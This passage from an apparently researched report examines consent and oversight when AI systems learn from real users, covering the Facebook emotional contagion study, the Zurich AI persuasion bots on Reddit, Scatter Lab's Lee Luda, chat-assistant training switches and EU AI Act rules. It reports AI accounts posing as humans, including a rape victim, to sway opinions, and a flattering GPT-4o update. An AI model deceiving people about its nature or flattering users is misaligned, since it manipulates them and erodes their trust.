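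Training simulators on real conversations helps with some of this. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) found that small models trained this way could imitate customers well, while conversations from a larger model only told to act as a customer scored very low for realism. But *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that most specially trained simulators cover less of their assigned task. Its own simulator, UserLM-2.0, did best overall, though real conversations still led it by 28.2% on naturalness. Greater realism can also make an assistant look worse, because it exposes weaknesses that overly cooperative simulators hide, according to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026).

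The blind comparison with 283 people suggests that an imperfect simulator can still be useful for training. Predicting how a product will develop over months is harder, because small differences in how users react affect every later round.

Praise is one such difference. Kongsilp's lifelike shopper praised 40% of perfect purchases and plainly accepted another 20%, yet the strict reader still found too few lessons. In the real ChatGPT conversations that Naous and colleagues used, only 1.3% of users' follow-up messages contained praise, 14% contained criticism and the rest were neutral. The figures aren't directly comparable, because ordinary chat differs from shopping and many of ChatGPT's replies weren't perfect, but a reader that needs clear approval would probably find even fewer lessons among real users.

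Real customers can also leave. Three of Kongsilp's year-long runs ended with models that scored 0 on the exam, but their simulated users were still sending them 30 requests a day.

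## Consent: what people were told and what they could refuse

Real users, unlike simulated ones, can object to an experiment, and they may have agreed to much less than the researchers assume. Accepting a product's terms lets someone use the product. Agreeing to share data for training lets the developer train a model on that person's messages or reactions, and other people will use that model. Becoming a research subject normally requires informed consent.

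People can agree to use a system without agreeing to let it learn from them. Visitors to BlenderBot 3, for example, could accept Meta's terms and still withhold their conversations. The players in Suhr and Artzi's study knew that they were training later agents. In the three disputes below, researchers or companies relied on a weaker agreement than they needed, or had none.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

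For one week in January 2012, Facebook left some emotional posts out of people's news feeds to find out whether friends' emotions are contagious. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) report the results for 689,003 people in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. One group saw fewer posts with positive words and another saw fewer with negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the person. Two control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random.

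People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words themselves, a drop of 0.1 percentage points. Participants who posted that week wrote about 200 words on average, so that is roughly one fewer positive word for every five people.

Participants didn't know about the experiment. The researchers argued that everyone accepts Facebook's Data Use Policy before opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". They added that software counted the words, so no researcher read anyone's posts, and that the hidden posts were still on friends' own pages.

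Two of the three authors had been at Cornell University, but its review board decided that the study fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. As a private company, Facebook didn't have to follow the US rule on human subjects either. The journal let the paper stand, but its editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Facebook later admitted that it had gone about the study the wrong way, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

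The claim of informed consent is weak. A general policy on data use doesn't explain a particular experiment, and people couldn't refuse this one without giving up Facebook. The small effect is a better defence, though not a complete one. An average can hide larger effects on a few people, and the study measured only words in posts, so it couldn't detect the effect on someone who felt worse and didn't post.

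### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In 2025, moderators of r/changemyview revealed that researchers linked to the University of Zurich had secretly been running AI accounts there. People post opinions on this section of Reddit and invite others to argue against them. They award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and the researchers used deltas to measure persuasion. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 AI comments over about four months. The number of people affected is harder to establish, since anyone who opened a thread could read the comments.

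The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The community's rules banned AI-generated comments, so members had in effect been told that they were arguing with people.

The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cites warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion. The researchers told the moderators that the study would not have been feasible if they had disclosed the AI, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

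A university ethics committee saw the plan for the Reddit study in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with Reddit's rules. The researchers followed neither recommendation.

The university's position changed after the experiment became public. According to the moderators, it had formally warned the principal investigator but considered the risks minimal and saw no good reason to suppress the results. It then told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). It also told Swissinfo that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left before the study began. The researchers later apologised, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly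 and coordinate with online communities in advance.

The researchers were right that a label saying "written by AI" would have changed what they were measuring, but they had other choices. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who study misinformation, accept that researchers may disguise a study's exact purpose at first, provided that people know they are taking part in research and agree to the use of their data, according to Swissinfo. The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum. That method avoids deceiving anyone, although it can't show how the original posters would have responded.

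A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch story suggests asking the community in general terms whether it would accept deceptive posts for research, without saying when they would appear. The reader expects most members would have refused.

Asking individuals for consent might not have been enough. Sara Gilbert of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab argued that the study harmed the forum because members can no longer be confident that they are talking to people. That loss of trust also affects members who never read an AI comment.

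### Lee Luda and the borrowed messages

The South Korean startup Scatter Lab gave its chatbot, Lee Luda, the persona of a 20-year-old student. The chatbot attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. In January 2021, complaints about its racist, homophobic and ableist replies led to press coverage and then an investigation by the country's privacy regulator.

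Scatter Lab had built the chatbot with private messages from the messaging app KakaoTalk. It had collected them through two other products, Science of Love and Text At, which analysed the emotions in people's conversations. A news report in the AI Incident Database counts 9.4 billion conversations from about 600,000 people. That is more than 15,000 per person, so "conversations" probably means single messages. Verdict reports that the data included information on 200,000 children under 14, and that training data containing names later appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

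Scatter Lab maintained that there was "no legal issue" because users had consented. Its app, Science of Love, displayed "By logging in, you agree to the privacy policy". Critics quoted by The Asia Business Daily objected that Korean law requires separate consent for each item. The Korea Times (2021) reported that the company told users it would use their data but gave them no choice, and never asked the other person in each conversation for consent.

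The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* reports that the regulator found eight violations. The regulator issued corrective orders and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (US$92,900), about 15 US cents for each person whose messages Scatter Lab had used. Some of the people affected sued, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists a civil judgment of 12 June 2025 as under appeal.

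Lee Luda was the only one of the three systems built from users' data, and that data came from users of other apps. There is no evidence here that Lee Luda learned from the people who chatted with it, or that the Zurich researchers retrained their bots on the replies they received. Facebook's experiment hid posts by a fixed rule that didn't change in response to participants' reactions. The three cases are therefore evidence about consent, but not about what happens when a system learns from its own users.

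### What the chat assistants' settings cover

Most people now meet the question of training consent as a switch in a chat assistant's settings. In late 2025, the companies' own policies set these defaults for personal accounts:

| Assistant | Training on chats | What a user lost by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On unless the user turned it off | No main feature |
| Claude | Users had to choose, but the switch was preset to on | No main feature |
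| Gemini | On for adults unless the user turned it off | Saved chat history |

All three companies excluded business accounts by default. Default settings can change quickly. Until August 2025, Anthropic didn't train on consumers' chats by default. People who had chosen Claude for that reason then had to notice the new switch and turn it off to keep their chats out of training.

Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies at that time, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down could make the conversation available for training even if the user had opted out. A user might reasonably think the button only commented on one reply and not realize that it also gave permission to use everything above it.

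EU data protection law defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. A setting that is on by default is poor evidence of those wishes, because a person who leaves it on may have agreed to it or may never have seen it. A company may have another legal ground for using the data, but then it shouldn't call the arrangement consent.

The switches that turn off training also do not let people refuse an A/B test. A customer who uses one can still receive an experimental model, and the company can use their behaviour to help decide whether to release it.

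### The EU's rules on real-world tests

The EU's AI Act has rules on consent to tests, but they cover few of the products in these cases. Article 60 applies to tests of "high-risk" AI systems outside the supervised schemes known as regulatory sandboxes. High-risk systems include those used for hiring or credit scoring, and some AI in regulated products. The article covers only tests run before the system goes on the market or into service.

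The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets these conditions, among others:

- The developer submits a testing plan and a national authority approves it. In many cases, 30 days without an answer counts as approval.
- The test lasts no more than six months, with one possible extension of six months.
- Participants give informed consent under Article 61.
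- People can effectively reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

AI Act Explorer's *Article 61* lists what participants must be told before a test, including its purpose and conditions, how long they will take part, any likely inconvenience, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They may refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason or being put at a disadvantage, and they get a dated copy of their consent. Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but only if the test doesn't harm participants and their data is deleted afterwards.

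Article 61 doesn't specifically require a developer to explain that a participant's reactions may remain in the model. The duty to describe the nature of the test could include this, and a developer testing a learning system would be wise to assume it does.

Article 15 separately requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop. For example, a hiring system might rank some applicants low, so that employers seldom interview them, and then learn from the resulting lack of successful hires to keep ranking similar applicants low. Article 15 also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

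The EU changed the scope and the dates in 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended Article 60 to AI in products such as toys and lifts. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for another group of products, which now includes machinery. These tests also need informed consent, but the conditions carried over from Article 60 don't include the one about reversing decisions.

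The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the delay to the high-risk rules the most consequential change. The dates are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Tests and consent (Articles 60 and 61) | 2 August 2026 |
| Feedback loops and poisoning (Article 15), for high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
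| The same rule, for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The consent rules therefore already apply, but the rule on feedback loops, in Article 15, doesn't yet. Even after those dates, most systems already on the market will be covered only if their design changes significantly. It isn't clear whether routine retraining counts as such a change. If it doesn't, a system could learn from its users for years without falling under Article 15.

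Articles 60 and 61 would probably not have required consent for the A/B tests that Meta, OpenAI and Cursor ran, because general chatbots, news feeds and code editors aren't normally high-risk and the products were already on the market. Other laws, including those on data protection, may still apply.

### Leaving after the model has learned

Under Article 60, people who withdraw can ask for "immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data", but their withdrawal doesn't affect activities already carried out. A model already trained on someone's reactions might fall under either provision, so the article doesn't settle what happens to that training when the person withdraws.

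Under Anthropic's policy in late 2025, users could turn training off. The company would then stop using their stored chats in future training, but models already trained on those chats would stay as they were.

Removing someone's influence completely can be very difficult. Suppose a company retrains its model every five hours and a customer withdraws after 30 days, or 144 updates. The company could restore the checkpoint from before the customer's first reaction and repeat every update without that customer's data. But the other customers' data would still reflect that customer's influence, because they had spent the month reacting to models the customer had helped to train. Different models would have written different replies and received different reactions.

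Some designs make withdrawal easier. Suhr and Artzi retrained on all their data in every round, so they could have left a player's games out of the next round. Kongsilp's design gives each user a separate adapter, which a company could delete. A company can also wait a few weeks before training on new data to give people time to change their minds, but it could not then keep a five-hour training cycle.

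Most people's data has little influence on a model once the data itself is deleted. One customer's ordinary votes among ten million will hardly change the model, and rebuilding it to remove them would be a poor use of money. Private text is a greater concern because a model may memorise and repeat it. Each person's influence is also larger in a small group, such as the MultiRef players. Developers should therefore tell people, before they agree, which traces of their data can be deleted and which can't.

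A company has less excuse for not deleting a user's text on request if the text is stored separately from the model. Scatter Lab promised to take steps to keep such data out of the database of its chatbot, Lee Luda, but The Asia Business Daily reported that the company hadn't explained how to request deletion. Users wanted it to destroy all the KakaoTalk data.

### People who never agreed to the change

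Even full consent from everyone who supplies training data doesn't protect the people who use the resulting model. Someone who had turned off training on their ChatGPT conversations would still have received the flattering GPT-4o update, which other people's ratings had helped shape.

Any software update can change a product without its users' agreement. A company that redesigns a menu can describe the new one, but the developer of a learning system may not know what has changed. Before Meta tested its chatbot, the researchers could have warned users that it had learned to say goodbye too early only if they had already found the problem.

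Asking users to approve each change wouldn't work. With a new checkpoint every five hours, they would soon accept every request without reading it. It would be more useful to let them choose between a version that keeps changing and one that stays fixed for several months. Customers could then refuse changes by choosing the fixed version, though it would still need security fixes.

The changes can also affect people who don't use the product. For example, a coding model's mistakes can affect anyone who relies on a program it helped write.

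Consent offers these people little protection, because the developer often can't identify them. They depend on duties that apply whether or not anyone consents, such as testing the system before release, monitoring it afterwards and being able to restore an earlier checkpoint quickly. The AI Act follows this approach for high-risk systems. Recital 155 (available on AI Act Explorer) describes monitoring after release as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn.

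### Is an experiment worse than a release?

Defenders of experiments on customers point out that companies change their products anyway. Suppose a chatbot has 50 million users and a planned update would harm one in every thousand of them. If the company releases it to everyone, it harms 50,000 people and may never find out. If it first tries the update on 1% of users, it harms about 500, discovers the problem and stops. A rule that requires consent for the test but not for the release would encourage the company to skip the test.

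This is a strong argument for comparing versions before releasing them, and it explains why some of the anger at Facebook is odd. The company could have hidden emotional posts from every user, with no control group and no published results. That would have affected far more people, and nobody outside the company would have known.

But the calculation assumes that the test measures the harm, that the company acts on the result, and that the company would otherwise have released the update. OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update did not measure the harm, so it helped to justify the release instead of preventing it.

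The Zurich experiment does not meet the third condition. No company was about to release those accounts into r/changemyview, so the experiment increased people's exposure to AI-written comments instead of reducing it. Others may well be running similar bots there, but the researchers' bots didn't replace any of them.

One argument for strict consent, apart from preventing physical or emotional harm, is that people have an interest in deciding whether somebody may experiment on them, even if the experiment turns out to be harmless. Another is that researchers are poor judges of the risks in studies they badly want to run. Supporters of strict consent needn't oppose field experiments. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Zurich study unethical without qualification, but they titled their piece *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*.

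Strict consent requirements can bias a study's results, because people who volunteer may differ from those who don't, and telling people what a study is about can change how they behave.

Clear notice and an easy way to opt out seem enough for tests of small changes that a company could reasonably release, such as two wordings of the same answer. Researchers should ask for specific consent when they deceive people, deliberately try to change their emotions or beliefs, or give them a version they suspect is harmful. By that standard, Facebook should have asked for consent, even though it was free to adjust its news feed.

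Asking people for consent is often practical in studies of loneliness or dependence, because researchers already need their cooperation to follow them for weeks and question them repeatedly. Most participants in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial stayed to the end.
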